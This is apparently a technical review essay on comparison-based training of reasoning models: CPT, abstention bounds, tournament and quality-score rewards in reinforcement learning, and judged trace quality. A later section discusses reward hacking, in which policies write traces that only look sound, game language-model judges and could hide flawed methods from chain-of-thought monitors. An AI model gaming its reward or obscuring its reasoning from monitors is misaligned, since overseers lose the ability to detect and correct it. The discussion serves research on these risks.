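The CPT model's advantage is that it answers more of the answerable questions correctly. The reported rates imply that it wrongly declined 4.1% of them, compared with 5.6% for the model trained on general data. This 1.5-point difference is less than half of the 3.5-point gap in accuracy, so the CPT model must also have given fewer wrong answers.

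The choice of general data matters a lot. In an earlier trial with a 4B model, another general-purpose set lowered mathematics accuracy by almost 15 points. We also don't know whether the general data's higher F1 would have remained after reinforcement learning, where Li and colleagues expect CPT to have its main advantage.

### The missing experiment

There is stronger evidence for training in judging than for comparing in particular. Duo and colleagues held the number of training steps fixed and found that training models to judge single solutions improved their performance in mathematics. No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of pairing in training that comes before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues varied which traces they paired, for example by leaving out pairs from the same model, but every version of CPT still used pairs. Across these versions, Normal Prompt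 F1 at 14B ranged only from 64.8 to 66.2.

*V1* (2026) has the closest design. It trains one model to compare solutions and another to score them singly, with identical settings apart from the judging prompt and reward. The single-solution judge gives a score from 1 to 10, rescaled to a number v between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward is:

reward = 1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

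A score of 0.9 for a correct solution earns a reward of 0.9, while a score of 0.5 earns nothing. Without this cutoff, the model could settle on 0.5 for every solution, and its ability to solve problems collapsed. Both models in *V1* learn to judge and solve at the same time, so a difference between them would show which kind of judging works better alongside solving. The answer could be different for judging learned before solving.

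A direct test would use CPT's traces and teacher to build two versions of the training data. In one, the teacher would compare traces A and B, as it does now. In the other, it would read each trace alone, with the same reference answer, and write an analysis ending in "acceptable" or "unacceptable". It could still point out that crossing out the sixes is invalid. Both versions would use the same vote over eight verdicts, and training on each would be followed by the same SFT on worked solutions and the same reinforcement learning.

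Each CPT example contains two traces, so an equal number of single-trace examples would cover only half as many traces. The fairest way to match the amount of data is probably to match the amount of text the teacher writes, since CPT's loss covers only that text.

A third version could show both traces together but ask for a separate verdict on each. If this version did as well as CPT and the single-trace version did worse, the benefit would come from seeing the traces side by side, and ranking them would be unnecessary. If all three did equally well, developers could train on single traces instead of pairs.

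The test should measure mathematics, abstention and accuracy on answerable questions. It needs several training runs for each version, because the difference between two kinds of judging may well be smaller than CPT's narrow lead over the volume-matched control. Based on Li and colleagues' timings, three runs each of the paired and single-trace versions at 14B would take about 400 hours on 16 processors, not counting the SFT on worked solutions or the teacher's new verdicts. Starting with the 4B model would take less compute.

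## Why would judging other traces improve a model's own reasoning?

A model could learn to spot the invalid step in trace B and still cross out the sixes when it solves a problem itself. There are two main explanations for why judging might help anyway. Li and colleagues argue that comparing traces gives the model an inner score for reasoning, which it applies to its own traces when deciding whether to answer. Duo and colleagues argue that a model trained to judge drops bad lines of reasoning sooner while solving a problem.

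No published work appears to have measured the inner score in a CPT model, and some published results don't fit the argument for it. There is better evidence that training a model to judge helps it recover from a mistake partway through a trace.

### Applying the score to its own traces

The argument starts from the rule behind the four comparison labels, under which the model accepts a trace only if its score reaches a threshold. The model can err by rejecting a sound trace or accepting a flawed one.

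Proposition 2 limits how much either error rate can grow when the score moves from the compared traces to traces that the policy writes:

error on own traces ≤ error on compared traces + δ + μ

Here δ is the share of the policy's own traces that are unlike any compared trace, and μ is the share of compared traces that score close to the threshold. Suppose the model accepts 10% of the flawed traces in the comparisons, δ is 0.05 and μ is 0.08. The model then accepts at most 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 23% of its own flawed traces.

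The proof matches each of the policy's traces with a compared trace of the same kind, sound with sound and flawed with flawed. Two traces are close if the model's internal representations of them, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads them, are less than a given distance apart. Li and colleagues assume that the score changes smoothly, so close traces have similar scores. If the compared trace scores far enough from the threshold, a close policy trace must score on the same side. An extra error therefore requires either a policy trace with no close match or a compared trace that scores near the threshold.

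The proof is valid, but it comes without measurements of the three numbers. Even the 10% is hard to estimate from CPT's training task, because the judge there reads two traces and the reference answer, while the inner score has to work on one trace without the answer. A model could do well at the comparisons and have a much higher error rate on single traces.

For mathematics, it is reasonable to expect a small δ because the compared traces came from Qwen3 models of the same sizes as most of the trained policies. But those traces had a much lower length limit than the traces the policy could write during reinforcement learning. The Llama policy also comes from a different family from the Qwen3 models, although CPT still raised its abstention score.

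The larger gap is in subject matter, since most AbstentionBench questions are unlike the answerable mathematics problems in the comparisons. For example, a trace about the right dose for a dog of unknown weight has no obvious partner among the compared traces. If most such traces have no partner, δ is close to 1 and the bound is uninformative for the questions on which Li and colleagues measured the improvement.

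Smoothness also makes it harder to keep μ small. Traces A and C use the same method and differ only in an arithmetic error, so their representations may be close together. Suppose smoothness limits the gap between their scores to 0.4. If A is above the threshold and C is below it, at least one of them is within 0.2 of the threshold. Adding more near-misses like C to the training data therefore puts more traces close to the threshold, where a small change can flip the decision.

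### From a low score to a refusal

Proposition 3 connects the score to abstention. It assumes that the model declines to answer exactly when its own trace scores below the threshold, and that every trace for an unanswerable question is flawed. If α is the share of sound traces that the model rejects, β is the share of flawed traces that it accepts, and g is the share of its traces for answerable questions that are sound, then:

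- share of unanswerable questions declined = 1 − β
- share of answerable questions declined = (1 − g)(1 − β) + gα

Accepting fewer flawed traces raises both shares. This example uses g = 0.8:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces accepted (β) | 50% | 40% |
| Sound traces rejected (α) | 5% | 5% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 50% | 60% |
| Answerable questions declined | 14% | 16% |

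To keep unnecessary refusals at 14%, the model would also have to halve α, from 5% to 2.5%. Li and colleagues state in a summary table in their appendix that lower error rates reduce false abstention, but by their formula a lower β increases it.

The extra refusals are not necessarily a loss, because they all fall on questions for which the model had produced a flawed trace, and many of its answers would therefore have been wrong. AbstentionBench still counts these refusals as mistakes because the questions have answers.

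Li and colleagues assume the link between a low score and a refusal but do not test it. Their results for the 14B model allow a rough check. If the assumption holds, the model should reject flawed traces at the same rate whether or not the question has an answer. With the Normal Prompt, it declined 51.8% of unanswerable questions. It answered 85.2% of answerable questions correctly, and the remaining 14.8% consisted of only about 3.7% that it declined and 11.1% that it answered wrongly.

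So even if all of those refusals followed a flawed trace, the model declined at most a quarter of the answerable questions on which its reasoning failed. That is about half the rate for unanswerable questions. Marking errors could explain the difference only if more than two-thirds of the answers marked wrong were acceptable.

A more natural explanation is that the model often declines because of something in the question, such as a missing weight or a false premise, rather than because its own reasoning is poor. Telling the same model that it may decline also raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 51.8% to 62.5%, an effect the assumption doesn't account for.

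### Does the score survive reinforcement learning?

Under Proposition 4, the inner score stays useful if reinforcement learning changes the policy only a little. The measure of change is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never produce the same trace.

Let D be the total drift from the start of reinforcement learning to the end, T the number of updates, and Δ the most that one update can change the policy. Let ν be the initial share of sound or flawed traces, whichever is smaller. Then:

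rise in (α + β) ≤ 4D/ν ≤ 4TΔ/ν

The Qwen runs used about 150 updates. If each one moves the policy by up to 0.01 and ν is 0.2, the worst-case limit is 4 × 150 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 30. But α and β are both shares, so their sum can't exceed 2. A judge that guesses at random has a sum of 1, so the worst-case bound allows the score to become useless.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition describes a mechanism and is not a tight numerical prediction. They say the real drift must be far below the worst case because abstention changed so little. That reasoning is circular, since the small change in abstention is what the proposition is supposed to explain.

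The measured gains in mathematics set a minimum for the drift. During reinforcement learning, the 14B CPT model's average accuracy rose from 64.2% to 69.4%, so the probability of a correct answer changed by 0.052, and D on those tests was at least that large. If we treat wrong answers as flawed traces, ν was about 0.36. Even if the policy changed no more than the gain in accuracy requires, the bound allows α + β to rise by 0.58. A score that started with an error sum of 0.3 could then end at 0.88, only slightly better than a coin toss.

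The true drift is probably much larger, because small changes add up over a long trace. Suppose a trace contains 1,000 choices between two equally good wordings, and training raises the policy's probability of choosing one of them from 50% to 55% each time. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is then about 0.89, although the reasoning is no better or worse. GRPO's clipping does not prevent this, because it removes the incentive to push a single token's probability beyond set limits in one update but puts no comparable limit on whole traces.

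The bound also applies equally to a model without CPT, so it gives no reason for plain SFT models to lose more of their abstention than CPT models, the difference Li and colleagues want to explain.

### Similar outputs, different representations

Proposition 4 has a further gap. The score is computed from the model's internal representations, and reinforcement learning changes the parameters that produce them, so the same trace may have different representations after training. A limit on changes in the policy's outputs helps only if it also limits changes in the representations.

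Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have nearly identical output probabilities but very different representations. Their result covers a broad class of models, including GPT-style language models, in which the probability of the next token depends on how well a vector for the preceding text lines up with a vector for each possible token.

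For the proof, Nielsen and colleagues shuffle one model's token vectors to make a second model, then move the text vectors to match. As the token vectors get longer, both models put nearly all their probability on the same token, so their outputs become almost the same. But no linear transformation turns one model's arrangement of text vectors into the other's.

Nielsen and colleagues measure how close two distributions are using Kullback–Leibler divergence. A small divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, so their counterexample also applies to the distance in Proposition 4. They define a stricter distance that does guarantee similar representations, but Li and colleagues' argument does not use it.

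The theorem shows only what can happen. Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar representations in practice, among image classifiers that performed about equally well, but they had trained those models separately. Reinforcement learning after CPT starts from the CPT model and takes about 150 small steps, so the model's representations may well stay similar. Confirming this for a particular training run would require examining the model's internals.

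### Dropping bad steps early

Duo and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why judging would make a model better at mathematics, which Propositions 2 to 4 do not explain because they are about recognizing poor reasoning and declining to answer. The hypothesis starts from the idea that human experts discard unpromising approaches before working through them, while novices rely more on trial and error. A model that has learned what a valid solution looks like might likewise reject crossing out the sixes before writing it down.

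They tested two predicted signs of this, one of which was a change in style during the judging stage. At each step, they sampled ten outputs from the model in training and measured how unlikely these were under the original SFT model. The outputs became less likely during the judging stage, while their likelihood stayed about the same during ordinary RLVR.

The other sign was less backtracking. During the later solving stage, Duo and colleagues sampled 1,000 outputs per step and counted 14 words that often mark a change of direction, including "but", "however" and "wait". The model used fewer of these words, both in total and relative to the length of the text, so shorter answers alone do not explain the drop.

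Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither shows a model rejecting a bad step early. A change in style may have nothing to do with the quality of the reasoning, and a model that stopped checking its work would also write "wait" less often. The rise in accuracy makes the latter explanation less likely, but there is no matching word count for ordinary RLVR.

After training only on judging, the model's mathematics answers were about as long as before, so learning to judge did not make its solutions more direct. This result counts against the simplest version of the idea. Duo and colleagues suggest that such a model may write out its checks, and that it needs practice in solving problems to turn better judgment into shorter reasoning.

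*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports a more direct test. GPT-4.1 rewrote Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's traces on 1,545 problems as unfinished traces containing mistakes, which other models then had to continue. A model trained only to verify solutions reached the right answer clearly more often than the untrained model or one trained only to solve problems. The model trained to solve problems did only marginally better than the untrained one.

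This is good evidence that practice in judging can help a model recover from errors in its working. It doesn't test Duo and colleagues' hypothesis, which is about avoiding mistakes, because the traces already contain the mistake. A model could also do well by ignoring the unfinished trace and starting again. Running the same models on intact versions of the traces, and checking whether they point out the error in the flawed versions, would help separate these possibilities.

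That experiment trained the model to verify its own current solutions, so its judgment did not have to transfer from other models' traces. A CPT model learns to judge other models' traces, so its judgment does have to transfer to its own. No similar test of a CPT model appears to exist.

### Do judging and solving use the same parts of a model?

If a model used the same internal machinery to judge reasoning and to produce it, training one skill should improve the other. Research on simple arithmetic suggests that the two can be quite separate. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters as they labeled short worked sums valid or invalid. Some of the sums contained an error such as 5 + 8 = 16.

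To find which parts of each model produced its verdicts, the researchers estimated how much the verdict would change if an internal signal from one version of a problem replaced the matching signal from another. Less than 0.1% of the connections in each model were enough to reproduce its verdicts. Many of the important connections involved attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. These heads, in the lower and middle layers, checked whether the numbers in the solution matched each other. The models computed the sum mostly in higher layers, after this check.

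A model can contain the right answer to 5 + 8 and still not use it to check someone else's answer. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied signals from the higher layers into lower ones, error detection improved greatly, because the information needed for the check had been arriving too late.

That separation may matter less for a judge that writes out its analysis, because it can work out 5 + 8 in one sentence and compare the result with the trace in the next. Practice in judging might then help mainly by teaching a habit of writing useful checks, without any hidden score. This would explain transfer to solving, since the policy can write the same checks in its own traces.

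Evidence also suggests that models that reason at length have specialized parts for checking. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop a model from verifying its answers. The paper finds similar components in the base model it was trained from and in a general DeepSeek-R1 model. It does not claim to have found the full mechanism. Its task let the model check an answer against information in the prompt, so checks that rely on general knowledge may work differently.

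Training experiments give mixed evidence about a shared ability. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* includes a test of how accurately Qwen2.5 models judged another model's solutions:

| Model | No extra training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

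At the two smaller sizes, training on solving either left judging unchanged or made it worse. That would be surprising if both tasks relied on a single ability. But at 7B, training on solving improved judging almost as much as training on judging did. Solving and judging may therefore not be separate abilities in larger models, including most of those trained by Li and colleagues and by Duo and colleagues.

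The relation may also depend on the subject. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which studies how well models produce and verify factual claims, cites work in which models were better at generating answers than at verifying them, and cautions that different kinds of task may not share the same mechanisms. CPT's comparisons are all mathematical, which is another reason not to assume that an inner score learned from them drives abstention on questions about medicine or history.

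### How to test for an inner score

The usual tool for this is a probe, a small model trained to predict something from another model's internal representations. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) describes a suitable method. The researchers split each trace into parts that contain an intermediate answer, then trained a small two-layer network to predict from the representation at the end of each part whether that answer was correct.

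A probe for CPT would need labels other than answer correctness, because a probe trained on correct answers would learn to accept trace B. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also trains probes on the step where a trace goes wrong, which is closer to soundness. People or a strong teacher could label single traces as acceptable or unacceptable, including many like B. The CPT model would read each trace without the reference answer, and the probe would learn to predict the label.

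The probe would also have to do better than simple clues. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that long solutions and solutions written with low confidence are wrong more often. After the comparison also accounted for question difficulty, internal representations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across different questions, but they could still separate two answers to the same question. A test of CPT should therefore compare traces for the same problem and check that length and confidence do not explain the result.

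With its threshold fixed on the compared traces, the same probe could then test each part of Li and colleagues' argument:

- **Transfer.** Run the probe on the policy's own traces, including traces for unanswerable questions, and see how much its error rates rise.
- **Abstention.** Check whether the model declines when the probe's score is low. Then shift the model's representations in the direction that raises or lowers the score, and see whether refusals change. Without this step, the probe might be reading information that the model never uses.
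- **Survival.** Run the old probe on the same traces after reinforcement learning, and train a new one for comparison. If only the new probe works, the information is still there but the model represents it differently. If neither works, the information has probably gone.

The volume-matched control should go through the same tests. If its score were just as accurate and survived just as well, the score would not come from comparing traces.

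## What happens when comparisons supply the reward during reinforcement learning?

CPT works only if learning to judge other traces also helps the policy write better ones. Developers can avoid relying on this by running a separate judge during reinforcement learning and turning its comparisons into rewards. The judge can then penalize trace B, which crosses out the sixes, whenever the policy writes it. However, the comparisons require extra compute, and the policy may learn to write traces that the judge prefers even when their reasoning is flawed.

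### A tournament for groups with no signal

*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge only when checking answers provides no training signal. This happens when the rollouts for a problem are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. Training systems usually discard these uniform groups and sample more rollouts to fill the batch. In the paper's runs, which trained Mistral's 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3, nearly half of all groups were uniform. Most of these were all wrong early on, and all-right groups became more common as the policy improved.

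Mixed groups keep the ordinary answer reward. A uniform group goes to a tournament, which works as follows:

1. As each trace finishes, it meets up to three earlier traces from its group: the current best, median and worst. These are the anchors.
2. For each match, the judge reads the problem, the reference answer and the two solutions in random order. It chooses one or declares a tie.
3. A Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a strength β for each trace.
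4. The strengths are rescaled so that the best trace gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0. The usual advantage formula does the rest.

The third step is needed because the traces face different opponents, so their raw win rates are not comparable. This Bradley-Terry model has no neural network behind it. It is just one number per trace, fitted afresh for every group by minimizing:

loss = −Σ [o_ij log σ(β_i − β_j) + (1 − o_ij) log σ(β_j − β_i)] + ½ Σ β_i²

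The result o_ij is 1 if trace i beat trace j, 1/2 if they tied and 0 if trace i lost, but the method also allows less extreme values for wins and losses. Each match enters the first sum twice, once for each trace. The last term stops the strength of an unbeaten trace from growing without limit.

Suppose four rollouts for 16/64 all reach 1/4. Traces A and B are the same as before, E halves the top and bottom four times, and F gives the answer with no working. The judge picks A over the other three and E over B and F, and it rates B and F as tied.

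| Trace | Working | Points from 3 matches | Strength | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | divides by 16 | 3 | 1.15 | 1 | +1.43 |
| E | halves four times | 2 | 0.36 | 0.59 | +0.45 |
| B | crosses out the sixes | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.94 |
| F | none | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.94 |

Training now makes B less likely, even though its answer is right. The anchors don't reduce the number of comparisons in a group this small, because the second, third and fourth traces are compared with one, two and three earlier traces respectively, which covers all six pairs.

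As a side effect, the rescaling gives the best trace 1 and the worst 0 whenever the judge sees any difference between them, whether that difference is an invalid method or a slightly untidy sentence. In one published example, two solutions count the possible domains of a function in the same way and get the same correct answer, but the judge prefers the one that explicitly states why the domain can contain no other points.

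When every trace in a group is wrong, the tournament also has to reward a wrong one. In another published example, the problem is to find how many different scores are possible in a ten-question quiz, and the correct answer is 27. One solution is a guess of 41. The other gives 20, based on a claimed pattern in small cases of 2n scores after n questions. The judge prefers the second because it shows some reasoning and is closer to 27. The pattern holds for up to three questions, but after four there are nine possible scores, not eight. Rewarding this trace may encourage the policy to try small cases, which is useful, or to state patterns it has not proved.

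### How much of the gain comes from comparing?

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on three years of the AIME competition, a harder competition set, graduate-level science questions and coding problems. The table gives the average score over all six tests. "Single scores" means the judge marks each solution separately. Each group contains eight rollouts.

| Source of reward | Groups judged | Judge calls per group, on average | Rollouts per update | Average score |
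|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 0% | 0 | 908 | 46.3 |
| Single scores for every group | 100% | 8 | 712 | 47.3 |
| Full tournament for every group | 100% | 28 | 465 | 51.6 |
| Answer check, single scores for uniform groups | 47% | 3.8 | 660 | 51.3 |
| Answer check, full tournament for uniform groups | 45% | 12.5 | 459 | 53.5 |
| Answer check, anchor tournament for uniform groups | 43% | 7.7 | 455 | 53.9 |

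The anchor tournament beat the answer check by 7.6 percentage points. The gain was largest on AIME 2026, at about 13 points. Scores also rose by more than 5 points on coding, which Zhou and colleagues had removed from the training data. Two other large judges, both from the Qwen family, also produced substantial gains.

Most of the improvement did not require comparisons. Marking solutions one at a time in uniform groups raised the average from 46.3 to 51.3, and the full tournament added another 2.2 points. The contrast between the two versions is closer to a direct test of pairing than anything in the CPT experiments, because both use the same judge and the same rule for when to consult it.

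The single-score judge was at a disadvantage because it could give only 1, 0.5 or 0, with 0 for an incorrect solution. When every solution in a group is wrong, a judge that follows those instructions will give nearly every trace 0, so the model learns little or nothing from that group. That may be why this version still needed 660 rollouts per update. A finer scale could narrow the gap with pairwise comparison. The reported scores also have no error bars.

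Evidence from other kinds of reward learning is mixed too. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites one experiment in which training on preferences improved mathematical reasoning more than training on numerical values did, and an older one with Atari games in which neither approach was consistently better.

Each training update took 27% less time with the anchor tournament and 41% less with the full tournament, which compares every pair, because the system had fewer discarded rollouts to replace. These figures measure elapsed time, not total computation. The main judge has 685 billion parameters, compared with the policy's 8 billion, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that serving it takes extra hardware. The anchor tournament saved less time despite making fewer judge calls, probably because its policy wrote longer traces.

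### Comparing first, scoring later

The comparisons can also take place before reinforcement learning, as training data for a reward model that then scores rollouts one at a time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, do this with four criteria:

- **Macro-efficiency:** the trace avoids needless branches and repeated checks.
- **Macro-effectiveness:** the overall argument is coherent and stays on the problem.
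- **Micro-efficiency:** individual steps contain no padding.
- **Micro-effectiveness:** individual steps are valid and consistent with each other.

The two effectiveness criteria are about soundness, and trace B fails at least the second. The other two criteria reward efficiency, so a high score alone doesn't show that a trace is sound.

Long traces are hard to compare directly because they digress. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore have a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, link each step to the earlier steps it depends on, producing a graph that shows where the reasoning branches and rejoins. The judge compares summaries of the two graphs on the macro criteria and the main paths to the answers on the micro criteria, then combines its four verdicts. They have it judge each pair several times, in both orders, and keep only consistent preferences.

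The dataset contains 103,000 training pairs and cost about $5,000. Both traces in each pair reach the correct answer, so the labels could not depend on which answer was right. Human experts agreed with 90% of the labels in a sample of 400 pairs, not counting ties.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model was trained on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. It matched 88.6% of held-out labels, compared with 62.5% for ReasonFlux-PRM, a step-level reward model. The comparison favours the new model because it was trained on the same kind of labels.

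The stronger evidence comes from choosing among finished traces. When the reward model picked the best of 16 traces by Qwen3-8B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 44.7% to 64.0%, although the reward model's training data contained no wrong answers. With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 78.7%, while the better of two step-level models reached 76.7%. Some of these gains may be due to length, since long traces are wrong more often and the criteria penalize padding. Picking the shortest of the 16 traces would have been a useful baseline.

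### Adding the score to an answer check

For reinforcement learning, Zhang, Li and colleagues combine the quality score with the answer check:

reward = v × (1 − α + αq)

Here v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the quality score scaled to between 0 and 1, and α sets the weight given to quality. With the paper's choice of α = 0.2, a correct trace receives between 0.8 and 1, and a wrong trace receives 0 regardless of q. If every trace in a group is wrong, they all receive 0, so the model learns nothing from that group, unlike with the tournament.

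The table gives average accuracy on five tests of science and general reasoning, then on five of mathematics.

| Policy | Answer check only | With step-level model | With quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3 / 32.5 | 17.5 / 33.3 | 19.4 / 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9 / 44.0 | 30.1 / 44.5 | 31.1 / 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 27.9 / 20.4 | 29.8 / 23.2 | 31.8 / 24.2 |

Training with the quality score gives results 2 to 4 points higher than training with the answer check, and 1 to 2.4 points higher than training with the step-level model. The gain over the step-level model can't be credited to comparisons alone, because the two reward models were also trained on different data.

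The weight α matters a great deal. On the 7-billion-parameter model, raising it to 0.8 left accuracy at 28.1 and 43.8, about the same as with no quality score. The reward formula may explain this. Suppose one method is right 90% of the time with a quality score of 0.5, and another has a quality score of 0.95. The second method gets a higher average reward if it is right more than 82% of the time at α = 0.2, but at α = 0.8 that threshold falls to 56%.

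This also limits the paper's theorem that the combined reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the answer check. A policy that always solved 16/64 by crossing out the sixes would be optimal under the answer check, but not under the combined reward if trace A had a higher quality score. The proof treats the quality score as a bonus that cancels out over a trace, but the bonus at the end of the trace remains. A policy able to solve every problem would still gain nothing by giving wrong answers.

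Even with a small α, the quality score can have a large influence in some groups. If A has a q of 0.77 and B has 0.55, their advantages in a group with two wrong traces are +1.05 and +0.95, so B gains almost as much as A. But in a group of two traces like A and two like B, the advantages are +1 for those like A and −1 for those like B. These advantages are the same for any α above zero, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, and they would also be the same if the scores were 0.551 and 0.550.

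*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in single scores generally. As the rollouts in a group become more alike, their scores bunch together, and the division magnifies the judge's random errors. *ArenaRL* ranks the rollouts instead and spaces the rewards evenly. This helps if the judge is better at ordering similar traces than at scoring them, but evenly spaced rewards exaggerate small differences.

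### What the comparisons cost

Comparing every pair in a group of N rollouts takes N(N − 1)/2 judge calls. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes this as infeasible for judges that write out long reasoning before each verdict. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes the all-pairs win rate as one of the baselines for its tournament reward in long-form writing.

*ArenaRL* cuts the cost with a seeded knockout. Every rollout first meets one reference rollout, which the policy produces by always choosing its most probable token. The results seed a knockout bracket, so the strongest rollouts are less likely to eliminate each other early. The number of matches then grows in proportion to the group:

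| Rollouts | Single scores (N) | Seeded knockout (2N − 2) | Anchors (3N − 6) | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 18 | 28 |
| 16 | 16 | 30 | 42 | 120 |
| 64 | 64 | 126 | 186 | 2,016 |

*ArenaRL* judges each match in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. In a travel-planning trial with groups of eight, the policy trained with the seeded knockout beat a reference model's plans in 32.5% of untied cases, versus 32.9% for the policy trained on every pair. A double-elimination tournament with random seeding used as many matches as the seeded knockout and reached 30.2%. Tournaments with fewer matches can therefore work about as well as comparing every pair, at least on tasks where another language model judges quality.

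Consulting the judge only for uniform groups saves more calls. Zhou and colleagues' anchor tournament averaged 7.7 calls per group, slightly fewer than scoring all eight rollouts in every group. At that rate, 1,500 updates of 480 rollouts take roughly 700,000 verdicts, about as many as CPT's teacher gave. The tournament must also be rerun for every new policy.

Using a trained reward model takes an intermediate amount of compute. Zhang, Li and colleagues collected their comparisons once, and using the resulting model increased the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter policy from 176 to 196 GPU-hours.

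### Could the policy learn only to look sound?

The main objection to all of these rewards is that they depend only on how the reasoning appears to the judge. A policy could earn more by reasoning better or by writing traces that only look better, and sometimes the reward is the same for both.

This matters for safety as well as for mathematics. Developers read traces, often with automated monitors, to catch a model cheating or pursuing something it should not. OpenAI says it has focused this monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which is the internal use and reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT stands for chain of thought), OpenAI calls direct grading of traces one of the clearest risks to this monitoring, because models may learn to write misleading traces. Its policy is to avoid such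 grading.

A related failure is easy to produce when the judge grades one solution at a time. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small policies on grade-school mathematics with GRPO. The reward was a yes-or-no verdict from a language model judge that saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. The judge accepted more answers as training went on, while the policies' accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell.

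The policy can also exploit a reward for judging. *V1* trains one model to solve problems and to compare its own solutions, which improved its solving even without extra checking at test time. But *V1* warns against training on pairs in which both solutions are wrong, because the model may start writing empty solutions, which are easy to judge.

It is unclear whether comparing traces makes the reward harder to game. Zhou and colleagues argue that length, formatting and hedging sway single scores more easily than comparisons, but Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive rewrite flipped comparisons far more often than single scores. Neither claim comes from an experiment that trained a policy against each kind of judge for thousands of updates, with everything else held equal.

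### How strong is the objection?

Reasoning Arena has some protection against the failure in the yes-or-no experiment. Its judge is given the reference answer, and it compares traces only when their answers are all right or all wrong, so a polished trace with a wrong answer can't rank above one with a right answer. The combined reward of Zhang, Li and colleagues gives wrong answers zero reward. Accuracy on independent tests rose in both cases, which is evidence that the policies learned more than how to get high scores from a judge.

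These safeguards protect the answer better than they protect the trace. In a group where every answer is correct, a policy could get its answer by crossing out the sixes and then write a trace that presents it as a division by 16. The judge and anyone monitoring the model would see only trace A.

The two methods also differ in what they grade. Zhou and colleagues grade only the concise reasoning in the response, because a pair of complete traces could exceed 160,000 tokens. Their judge's input excludes any longer working, but the advantage still applies to every token in the rollout, so grading the response can indirectly influence that working. Zhang, Li and colleagues use a reward model to grade only the working that comes before the response, which is the text OpenAI tries not to grade.

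CPT avoids the objection more completely because its reward during reinforcement learning doesn't depend on how convincing the reasoning looks. As a result, CPT's reinforcement learning can't correct a flawed trace that reaches the right answer, whereas a tournament can.

Some evidence suggests that limited grading of traces does less damage than feared. OpenAI discovered that automated graders had been able to read traces during some of its recent models' training, and its investigation did not find that this had harmed monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. But accidental exposure is a weaker test than a reward designed to grade reasoning, and OpenAI kept its policy.

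Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Zhang, Li and colleagues report whether a monitor could still detect misbehaviour from their policies' reasoning traces. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that their policies' reasoning won more comparisons after training, but the judge was DeepSeek-V3.2, which had also labelled the reward model's training data. The policies could therefore have won more often by learning to produce reasoning that this particular judge rates highly.

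## Does the reasoning itself become sounder?

A model can score higher at mathematics and still reach as many of its right answers by flawed methods like crossing out the sixes. To test whether CPT changes the reasoning, Li and colleagues compared traces from their 14B CPT+RL and SFT+RL models on problems that both models got right or both got wrong. CPT+RL's traces did no better when both answers were right, which is where a trace like B would appear. They did better when both were wrong, but most of that advantage came from one competition, and the judge was the teacher that had labeled CPT's training data.

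### Traces with the same result

Each of the 600 pairs contains one trace from each model for the same problem. Both answers are right in 341 pairs and both are wrong in 259, so neither trace can win by being the only one with the right answer. Half the pairs come from OlympiadBench and a quarter each from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

As with CPT's training data, the judge's decision on each pair was a vote over eight verdicts. CPT+RL's trace won 140 of the 247 pairs with a clear winner. However, the judge chose the second trace in 151 of those pairs and the first in 96. CPT+RL won 45.2% of the time when its trace came first and 66.7% when it came second. Averaging these two rates corrects for the judge's bias toward the second trace and gives a win rate of 55.9%.

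| Pairs | Clear winners | Corrected win rate for CPT+RL |
|---|---|---|
| All | 247 | 55.9% |
| Both right | 144 | 49.9% |
| Both wrong | 103 | 64.6% |
| Both wrong, AIME 2025 | 36 | 83.0% |
| Both wrong, AIME 2024 | 34 | 53.1% |
| Both wrong, OlympiadBench | 33 | 55.6% |

If we treat the verdicts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is about 50% to 62%, so the overall lead could be due to chance. The result for wrong answers looks more reliable, with an interval of about 55% to 74%. But CPT+RL won 30 of the 36 wrong-answer pairs from AIME 2025 and only 37 of the other 67. Each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems supplied about five pairs in total, so a few problems that SFT+RL handled badly could account for much of the effect.

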